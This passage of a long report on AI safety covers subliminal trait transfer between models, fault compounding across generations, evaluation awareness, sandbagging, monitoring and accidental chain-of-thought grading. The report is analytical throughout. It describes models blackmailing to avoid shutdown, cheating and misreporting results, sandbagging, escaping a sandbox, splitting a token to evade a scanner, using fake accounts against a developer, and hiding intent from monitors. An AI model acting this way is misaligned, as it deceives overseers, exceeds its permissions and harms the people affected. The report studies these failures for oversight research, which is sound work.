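In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when the output has no visible connection to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and think about them all the time, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the cat instructions, on the remaining replies. The student then names the cat as its favourite animal, when asked, much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

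Students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) argues that a successor could therefore inherit misalignment from a dataset in which every example is safe.

Cloud and colleagues' main condition was that teacher and student start from the same base model, and a simplified version of their mathematical argument makes the reason clear. Let both models start from the same internal numbers, and let the teacher's trait consist of a small shift Δ in those numbers. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the internal numbers. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's moves the student by an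 amount proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's shift is

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step either moves the student towards the trait or has no effect on it. The input can be anything, including a list of numbers, so filtering out mentions of cats doesn't help. If the two models start from different internal numbers, their outputs differ for many reasons unrelated to the trait, and the argument no longer holds. The argument also covers only one small step, while real training takes many.

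In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the cat instructions mostly amount to adding one fixed direction, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal activity. Fine-tuning on the numbers gave the student a closely aligned direction. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. This would explain why a shared base matters, since two different models represent the same idea in different ways. It also explains why some traits didn't transfer. For four of the sixteen animals tested in one model, adding the direction didn't change the model's stated preference, and students didn't pick up those preferences either.

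Nief and colleagues consider the effect too fragile to be a dependable channel. It appeared when they used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and was strongest with medium-sized add-ons. It vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when it was given the standing instructions used in its training, but in only 13 percent without them, compared with 9 percent before any training.

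More recent results are less comforting. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect under full fine-tuning, and also between models that differ in their starting numbers, pretraining data, size or design, although transfer between different models was much weaker. With one family of small models, 97 percent of students that shared a base model with the teacher ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting numbers and the order of their training data, 19 percent did, with a typical gain of less than one point. A shared base is therefore not strictly necessary, but it makes a very large difference in this setting.

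A shared base model seems to matter less when the teacher scores text instead of writing it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models this way in 26 of 30 pairings. Askin and colleagues tested mid-sized models, using a misaligned teacher and students that shared its base. The misalignment transferred more strongly than when the students trained on text written by the teacher. An ordinary AI grader gives one score for a whole answer, which carries far less information than a probability for every word, so these results probably overstate what a grade can pass on. Still, they show that keeping a suspect model from writing any training data is not enough to make a lab safe.

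Ordinary prose can also pass a trait from one model to another. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes earlier work in which a simple set of concise answers transferred biases between model families, and none of the defences the researchers tried could reliably detect them. In other work, a bias still transferred after the text was faithfully paraphrased, and even when the text openly contradicted it.

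How much subliminal learning matters at a lab depends on whether the teacher and student models share a starting point. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra from scratch, so it shares none with earlier models. But Anthropic's researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to write training examples for Claude Sonnet 4 itself, and subliminal learning works best when a model teaches itself. Those examples could have passed on any unnoticed quirks along with the good conduct. However, much of the evidence comes from small models and harmless preferences for animals, and such preferences may be easier to pass on than a complicated habit like hiding mistakes.

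### When an AI engineer introduces the fault

An AI system can also damage its successor through its engineering work. *RSI Control* (Zhou and Sehwag, Scale AI, October 2026) found that leading models, when told to, could often plant a hidden fault in a successor while doing their assigned work well, and that AI monitors missed some of these cases.

AI systems can undermine safety training without deliberately planning to. In the August project at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of automated researchers at work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4 percent. Claude was already known to cheat by taking test answers from a remote server and by reporting only its best results. A safety method that scores well because of cheating may fix very little, and developers who trust the score would then use the method on the next model.

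Gong and colleagues give an example of how a one-off mistake can become permanent. A coding agent finds a way around a permission check and saves it as a reusable skill. The skill helps the agent finish tasks and earn high scores, so the agent uses it again. If a lab then trains a new model on records of that work, the new model may learn the same shortcut, and deleting the saved skill would not remove it from the model.

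### When do faults build up?

A single inherited fault may be tolerable. The bigger danger is that each generation has more of it than the last, and a simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates when that happens. Let m be the share of tasks on which a model shows some fault, such as reporting success when it has failed. As the model helps to train its successor, the fault grows by a factor k, and training adds a further amount n from new causes. Checks then catch and remove a share d of the total, which leaves the successor with

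m′ = (1 − d)(km + n)

Take k = 1.5 and n = 0.1 percent, and start with a model that does not have the fault at all.

| Share caught in each generation | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.19% | 0.20% |
| A third | 0.07% | 0.33% | 0.67% | 1.3% |
| A fifth | 0.08% | 0.60% | 2.1% | 15% |

If checks catch half, each generation keeps only 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the fault it inherits, and the level settles at 0.2 percent. If they catch a fifth, it keeps 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as much, and the fault grows without limit, or in practice until it is too common to miss. Growth stops being self-sustaining when (1 − d)k falls below 1, so the break-even point is

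d = 1 − 1/k

With k = 1.5, that is one third. Cutting n, the supply of new faults, lowers the level and gives a lab more time, but it doesn't change which side of the break-even point the lab is on. There would also be little warning, because after one generation the best and worst cases in the table differ by three faults in 10,000 tasks.

The value of k is unknown and must vary from fault to fault. Reinforcement learning could push it above 1, because training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between different models through number lists, which suggests that k is well below 1 for that route. If k is below 1, the fault can't grow past n/(1 − k), even if the checks catch nothing. Measuring k is also hard, because two generations can show the same fault after training on similar data. Gong and colleagues warn that similar failures in successive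 models don't prove that one inherited them from the other.

The value of d may change as AI takes over the checking. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay on Anthropic's alignment research, reports that Claude took on automated auditing and most of the transcript reading during 2025. This could raise d, because an AI system can read every transcript where people could read only a sample. Anthropic's automated code review is encouraging because it would have caught bugs that people missed, but it shows the benefit of adding an AI check to the human ones. If a lab replaces the human checks with an AI that shares the model's blind spots, d for those faults is close to zero however much the AI reads.

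The formula is also too optimistic because it applies the same d to new and inherited faults, even though inherited faults have already got past the checks once. Suppose a checker always catches one half of all possible faults and never catches the other half. Its catch rate for new faults is above the break-even point of one third, but every fault that reaches the next generation is of a kind it never catches. If the checker still misses those faults as they grow, the equation becomes m′ = km + (1 − d)n, and the fault reaches almost 6 percent after ten generations instead of settling at 0.2 percent. A high average catch rate is therefore not enough. A lab would need checks that differ from one generation to the next, or checkers that don't all miss the same faults.

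### Does good conduct carry over as well?

Good behaviour can also spread from one model or situation to another. When Askin and colleagues retrained misaligned models on good examples from a single topic and task, misbehaviour usually fell to near zero on other topics and tasks too. An aligned teacher had a similar effect on misaligned students. The choice of task affected the repair less than it had affected the original misalignment.

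Kutasov and colleagues have the best evidence from a lab's own models. They began with a known failure of the Claude 4 models, which in fictional dilemmas sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct in the tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

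The advice conversations were more efficient still. In these, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so they differ greatly from the tests. Yet training on 3 million tokens of them worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas closely modelled on the tests, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on AI-written documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. These improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

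This is a strong argument against the view that safety training only teaches a model to pass particular tests, and AI systems wrote most of the material. Seven months later, however, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of another Anthropic team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. In Kutasov and colleagues' own experiments, training that closely resembled the tests did generalise poorly, and the training that did better took many attempts to develop. They also found signs of the narrowness Lindsey describes. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test story when the AI character had a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what it believed than when asked what Claude believed.

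Pachocki gives a more general reason for caution, which is that both main kinds of current alignment training have weaknesses. The first kind grades conduct against a spec or constitution, and it is brittle outside the situations that training covered. In the July 2026 incident involving the company Hugging Face, for instance, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke the spirit of their training in other ways. The second kind tries to give the model good tendencies by having it read documents and stories, like Anthropic's, but later training can wear those tendencies away. A model that has to achieve very hard goals may learn to adjust its good-sounding reasoning to permit whatever achieves them.

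OpenAI has tested a version of this second approach. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) had shown with fairly small models that training on AI-written documents about misbehaving AIs increases misbehaviour, and that documents about well-behaved AIs reduce it. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same documents, either the good or the bad kind, and then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions close to their content. In realistic conversations, the good and bad documents mostly led to similar behaviour, with a blackmail test as one exception. In tests of agents, neither kind made a significant overall difference compared with using no such documents. On one benchmark,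 the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs even behaved better.

That result is limited to one kind of document and one model, which had no other safety training. It also suggests that the effects of some harmful material from an older model would fade in the same way. But it bears more directly on Pachocki's objection than Anthropic's result does. Kutasov and colleagues showed that their improvements survived reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour, which give a model no reason to abandon what it has learned. Anthropic did not test whether the gains from its August project survive long training on other kinds of task. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it. They write that developers will have to find a way to keep the rewards themselves consistent with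 the constitution to prevent this.

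## Can tests still show whether a new model is safe?

Developers test the finished model to find out whether its safety training worked. Capability evaluations measure what the model can do, and propensity evaluations, which labs usually call alignment evaluations, measure how it tends to behave.

Each kind of test supports its own argument for release. If a model fails at a dangerous task despite good tools and repeated attempts, the lab concludes that nobody can use it for that kind of harm and that lighter safeguards are enough. If a model could cause harm but didn't do so in the tests, the lab concludes that it probably won't do so in use. Both arguments rely on the absence of bad results, which is harder to interpret than a bad result would be. A single success at a dangerous task proves that the model can do it, while a failure may only mean that the testers didn't bring out the model's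 full ability.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model misbehaves on a share p of its tasks. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without misbehaving is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A thousand tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3 percent, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower that limit to one in a million, a lab would need three million tests without a failure.

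The bound holds only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use, and a small difference in wording can invalidate it. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. Those runs put the failure rate below 0.015 percent, but only for instructions that include the explanation. Without it, the rate was more than ten times that limit.

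### Tests run out of room

A capability test can set an upper limit on a model's abilities only if the model fails part of it. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but did not get the quick upper limit it had hoped for (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on watching the model work. Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

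When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, its main evidence on the model's AI research ability came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. In its November summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on a contest in training a small language model quickly and on what Anthropic had told METR. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

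None of this suggests that METR's conclusions were wrong, and its later assessment of Anthropic drew on much more internal information. But when an outside evaluator's own tests no longer set a limit, it has to ask the company for other evidence, so it loses some of the independence that made its opinion valuable.

Saturation also affects safeguards directly. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on running covert influence campaigns, and a version without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are fair, but a test can't give much warning if a very high score on it counts as inconclusive.

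Exercises with human experts are harder to saturate, but it is also harder to base a decision on their results. In one exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but wanted to know what number would have. He also doubted that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

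### Models that recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in its alignment tests, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation.

OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about its graders as contaminated, much like tests it saw during training. If a model did this in 96 percent of tests, only 40 of every 1,000 would be usable. If its good behavior depended on suspecting a test, passing all 40 would show only that it fails in less than about 7 percent of uses where it has no such suspicion, or 70,000 in a million.

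This is a worst case, since a model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2's frequent suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it has tried to measure how often the suspicion affects that behaviour. The blogger cheema (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores how strongly awareness of the test influenced the model. The judge linked that awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious gap, because correcting for a bias requires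 knowing its size and direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), reports a quick experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, had a planted opportunity to cheat on a task. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The blogger calls the work tentative, and this comparison covers one sentence in one environment. If the result holds more widely, tests that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate its cheating about fivefold.

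Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, notes that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when they see no real consequences. A model can be wrong about the consequences, as Mythos 5 was in July 2026. UK AISI had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but had left it access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

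Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasoned that nothing was real. This is good advice because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a test can do as much damage as one that intends harm.

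Newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' greater awareness of being tested. The cause matters for every later model, because only better training would also improve behavior outside the tests.

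Labs can't easily train this awareness away. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes removing every example that showed evaluation awareness from one stage of a model's training. The awareness still rose during the short reinforcement learning run that followed. If reinforcement learning produces it by default, successors will have it even if they don't learn it from an older model's writing.

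### Underperforming on purpose

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would undermine capability tests in particular. A lab that sees a low score on a dangerous task has to decide whether the model can't do the task or didn't try.

OpenAI reports that Astra, when told to, could strategically underperform in evaluations, or "sandbag", and evade even monitors designed to detect this. Because Astra was following instructions, the result doesn't show that it would sandbag unprompted. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1's internal use. That is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic's monitors would have recognised sandbagging, and OpenAI's result gives some reason to doubt that they would. According to the essay *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark sandbagged in Apollo's tests to preserve its deployment, and named Apollo and METR in its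 reasoning.

Tests of AI research ability are especially vulnerable to deliberate failure because they help determine when a lab must strengthen its safeguards against automated research. If a model's goal were to keep working on its successors under light supervision, scoring low would serve that goal. OpenAI points out that a monitor with access only to a model's actions can't easily distinguish deliberate failure from a lack of skill. The model's written reasoning can help, as long as it remains readable and honest.

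### Faults that nobody had thought to test for

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some staff access to a model designed to work on a single problem for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model also misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-release evaluations had not captured.

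In one case, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the result only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on called for submissions on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted the result publicly. The sandbox had also blocked earlier models, but they found no weakness and gave up. Their clean records were therefore partly due to a lack of persistence and skill, so a lab can't assume that a more capable successor will also have a clean record.

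In another case, a model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a security scanner blocked it from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself. The model said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

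OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that watches the whole task and can pause it. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need to begin with limited, monitored use.

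Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for the pause and its candour but thought it had treated only the symptoms. He wrote that a company which keeps patching the latest incident is "sitting on a time bomb", because the model will keep trying to get round its restrictions and will find new ways as it improves. He also noted that OpenAI had not explained why its earlier safeguards caught the problem only after it had happened.

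The results for Astra, which OpenAI released about six weeks later, support both sides. Astra's improvement over the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did carry over to some new situations. After Astra finished training, OpenAI built a test of how models react to warnings and access barriers. Sol tried to get around them in 64 percent of runs, and Astra in 19 percent. In another test, OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut near very hard hacking problems. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra never did, although OpenAI had not built training exercises to match that test.

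But UK AISI then tested Astra in a different scenario, based on real cases of models attacking open-source software projects during security exercises. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 simulated runs, or 12 percent. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how much that affected its behavior. Even so, Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test poorly predicted its behavior on a fairly similar one.

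### When AI systems write and grade the tests

AI systems now do much of the testing too. OpenAI's largest test of Astra's conduct used 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra wrote a new final turn for each conversation. An AI model simulated the software tools that Astra used, GPT-5.6 Sol judged how realistic the results were, and an AI monitor looked for misconduct. In OpenAI's tests of resistance to hostile requests, AI attackers wrote the requests.

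People could hardly do this work by hand. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need more than two years to read them all. They can read the ones the monitor flags, and it flagged 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063 percent) for serious misconduct, compared with 73 of Sol's. But those transcripts can reveal only the monitor's false alarms, so someone also has to read transcripts it passed to find what it missed. If a person spent two weeks reading 1,000 of those and found nothing wrong, up to 0.3 percent of the passed tasks could still contain serious misconduct, so the monitor might have missed more than four in five of the serious cases.

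A judge that misses failures also weakens the bound. If it catches a share c of them, n clean tests show only that

p is below about 3/(c × n)

A judge that catches half of all failures doubles the limit, which a lab can offset by running twice as many tests. But if the judge shares one of the model's blind spots, c is zero for that kind of failure, and the lab can't set a limit however many tests it runs.

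Researchers have found that AI judges favour their own work and that of similar models. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models judge summaries of news articles. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and this preference grew when the researchers trained it to recognise them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, and that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. This suggests that using another company's model as the judge would help, but perhaps less as models become more capable.

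Both studies used models that are now old, and preferring familiar answers is different from failing to notice familiar misconduct. A closer example of the problem is the Anthropic reward model that judged ethical dilemmas about as badly as Claude did. Anthropic at least treats the problem as a current concern, since its system card for Mythos 5.1 has sections on self-recognition bias and on possible blind spots in its automated audit.

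Human judges also have weaknesses, especially when they are in a hurry. When peralice skimmed some of Fable 5.2's work that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations made the grader look faulty. A closer reading showed that the grader was right. Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code by enough to change what the solution did.

Faster development leaves less time for closer reading. METR published its summaries for Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on June 9, September 1 and November 9, so the gap shrank from twelve weeks to about ten. OpenAI released its system card for Astra on September 3, clarified what its alignment tests could establish on September 9, and on September 22 corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had produced. Both changes were useful, but readers got them after the release. If AI systems shorten development further, a lab will have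 to delay releases to keep even the present amount of human reading.

### Making clean results more informative

Tests built from real work are harder for models to recognise. In OpenAI's simulation, the AI judge mistook Astra's simulated turn for the original 42.6 percent of the time (50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart). Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of these tasks. That is far below the rates in most alignment tests, though above the 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which Astra or Sol expressed such awareness, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is decent evidence that Astra's conduct improved for reasons other than recognising the test, although the check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't express.

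The researcher ivanov reports building alignment tests that models could not distinguish from production data. He also points out that a model that suspects a test all the time, including in real use, isn't a great problem. Tests mislead when the model can tell them apart from real use. A lab should therefore compare how often a model suspects a test during tests and during ordinary work. Without that comparison, a high rate in tests, such as 96 percent, is hard to interpret.

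Realistic tests are limited too, because they draw on what people asked earlier models to do. Before a model first worked for days on a single problem, there were no records of such work to build tests from. Replaying only the last turn of a conversation may also miss faults that develop over a long task.

Examining a model's internals can reveal test awareness that never appears in its written reasoning. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, this is how researchers learned that a Mythos model was recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without leaving any written trace. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* identified patterns of internal activity linked to test awareness, strengthened or weakened them, and measured how performance on safety tasks changed. This is close to the measurement cheema wants from Anthropic, because it estimates how awareness affects behaviour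 as well as how common it is. However, the study used openly available models. A lab that did the same with a frontier model would need to check that it had altered only the awareness.

Outside evaluators contribute tests the developer didn't think of, as UK AISI did with Astra, but they often have little time or access. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra, including two days of high-volume access with its reasoning visible. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 50.6 percent of Apollo's samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

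## Can people still follow what happens during training?

Besides testing a trained model, a lab can monitor its training by reading the code, the records of what the model does on practice tasks and the reasoning it writes along the way. Someone who sees the model cheat during training doesn't have to rely on a later test to provoke the same behaviour. But AI systems now produce far more of this material than people can read.

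### More code than people can read

Suppose a team's reviewers have just enough time to read every code change. If the team's output rises eightfold and the reviewing hours stay fixed, they can read an eighth of the code as carefully as before, or skim all of it. Anthropic measured an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer.

Anthropic describes its bottleneck in human code review as a sign of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some parts get faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

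1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If writing takes 80 percent of the time spent on a code change and review takes 20 percent, writing eight times as fast makes the whole process only about 3.3 times as fast. Review then grows from a fifth of the total time to two thirds. Even instant writing would make the process no more than five times as fast, and any further speedup would require spending less time on review.

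Anthropic's automated Claude reviewer can take on part of this work. It would have caught a third of the bugs that skilled engineers had missed and that later caused incidents. But this sample leaves out bugs that didn't cause an incident, and a mistake in training code may not cause one. The run can finish and produce a working model that behaves slightly differently than it would have without the mistake.

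Claude is already good at finding the cause of a fault when its effects are obvious. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. People knew something was wrong because jobs were crashing, and they could see when the crashes stopped, but they would have neither sign with a fault that changes a model's conduct without breaking anything.

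Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it mid-task less often than they did a year earlier. The company treats this as evidence that Claude's code works, and it probably is. However, corrections would also become rarer if people checked less closely, so this figure can't show how well people are following the work.

### Why reasoning can reveal intent

Current models write out much of their reasoning, so people don't have to infer everything from code and actions. This makes the models more monitorable. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone.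 For example, a model might delete a test file by mistake, as a reasonable clean-up or to cheat, and its reasoning may show which.

There is a good argument for trusting this evidence up to a point. A model solves hard problems partly by writing out the steps, so a complicated plan to cheat will often appear in the text. OpenAI avoids grading that text so that training does not reward the model for disguising it. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly for the same reason. If users could see the reasoning, the company would come under pressure to make it presentable. But Pachocki also notes that a model may not write down bad tendencies that it can act on without reasoning.

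Grading the reasoning removes this protection. Suppose a model attempts a coding task four times. Two attempts are honest but fail, and score 0. Two cheat and would each score 10, but a grader deducts 10 from one of them because its reasoning mentions the cheating. The scores are 0, 0, 0 and 10, so the average is 2.5. Only the attempt that cheated without saying so is above average, so training makes that behaviour more likely and everything else less likely, even though the deduction was meant to discourage cheating.

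OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported an experiment in which penalising models for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour, and the models learned to hide their intent. A few months later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several companies and UK AISI, called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. The paper asked developers to consider how their training decisions would affect monitorability.

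OpenAI found from an internal model's readable reasoning that, during reinforcement learning, the model sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, or asked OpenAI to leave its outputs out of training. In others it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. This would have been hard to learn any other way, because someone who saw only the model's actions might not have noticed that it was thinking about training. A model with bad aims could use the same kind of reasoning to protect them, even though some of it sounds conscientious.

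### Reasoning that labs graded by accident

In 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had broken its own rule against grading reasoning while training several released models. It found the errors by scanning past training runs with an automated system it had built to detect them. Some AI graders could see the reasoning of the models they were scoring. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the attempts.

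OpenAI then looked for damage by comparing the scores graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measurable difference. It also checked a standard measure of monitorability, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. The company repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on that measure, but did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

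OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood mostly agreed with the company. It judged that the evidence removes about 80 percent of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused about releasing the affected models.

The remaining concern comes from the scale of the training. In its review, Redwood Research considers a hypothetical case in which a model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those cases. That would be 15 attempts in every million (the review gives ten times as many, apparently by mistake). OpenAI's comparison of graders could easily miss such a small effect, because even graders without access to the reasoning may disagree about 3 percent of the time when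 their instructions differ slightly. But Redwood guesses that the whole run may have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, the marked-down attempts would contain about 150 million tokens, which might be enough for the model to stop mentioning those goals. The monitorability measure could stay the same, because nothing else about the reasoning would have changed.

OpenAI had some evidence against this too. It ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning, and all but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood Research finds the experiments convincing for the features they tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but a rare admission of bad aims might disappear faster. Redwood puts the chance that the models learned to suppress such admissions at about 3 percent. It also says that OpenAI's case would not persuade a reader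 who assumed the company was presenting evidence selectively. That assessment is fair, and outsiders often face this problem. OpenAI knows how much reinforcement learning it did but doesn't publish the figure for commercial reasons.

Anthropic made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. Another had already affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes.

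Faults like these don't cause a crash. The labs had a clear rule and people who cared about it, yet several models went through training before anyone discovered the problem. Redwood Research expects such errors to become more likely as companies hand more development to AI systems, which tend to do well on the parts someone might check and could miss the rest. But OpenAI found its error with an automated scan, so automation can also help people catch mistakes they have missed for months.

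The consequences may also outlast the affected models. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a successor could learn to write equally uninformative reasoning even if nobody ever grades it. Rewarding a model for answers that look good can also change its reasoning, because what it learns about writing answers carries over to how it writes its reasoning. Redwood thinks either effect could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. A lab that enforces its rule perfectly from now on may therefore still see its models' reasoning become less informative.

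### Less of the reasoning is in writing

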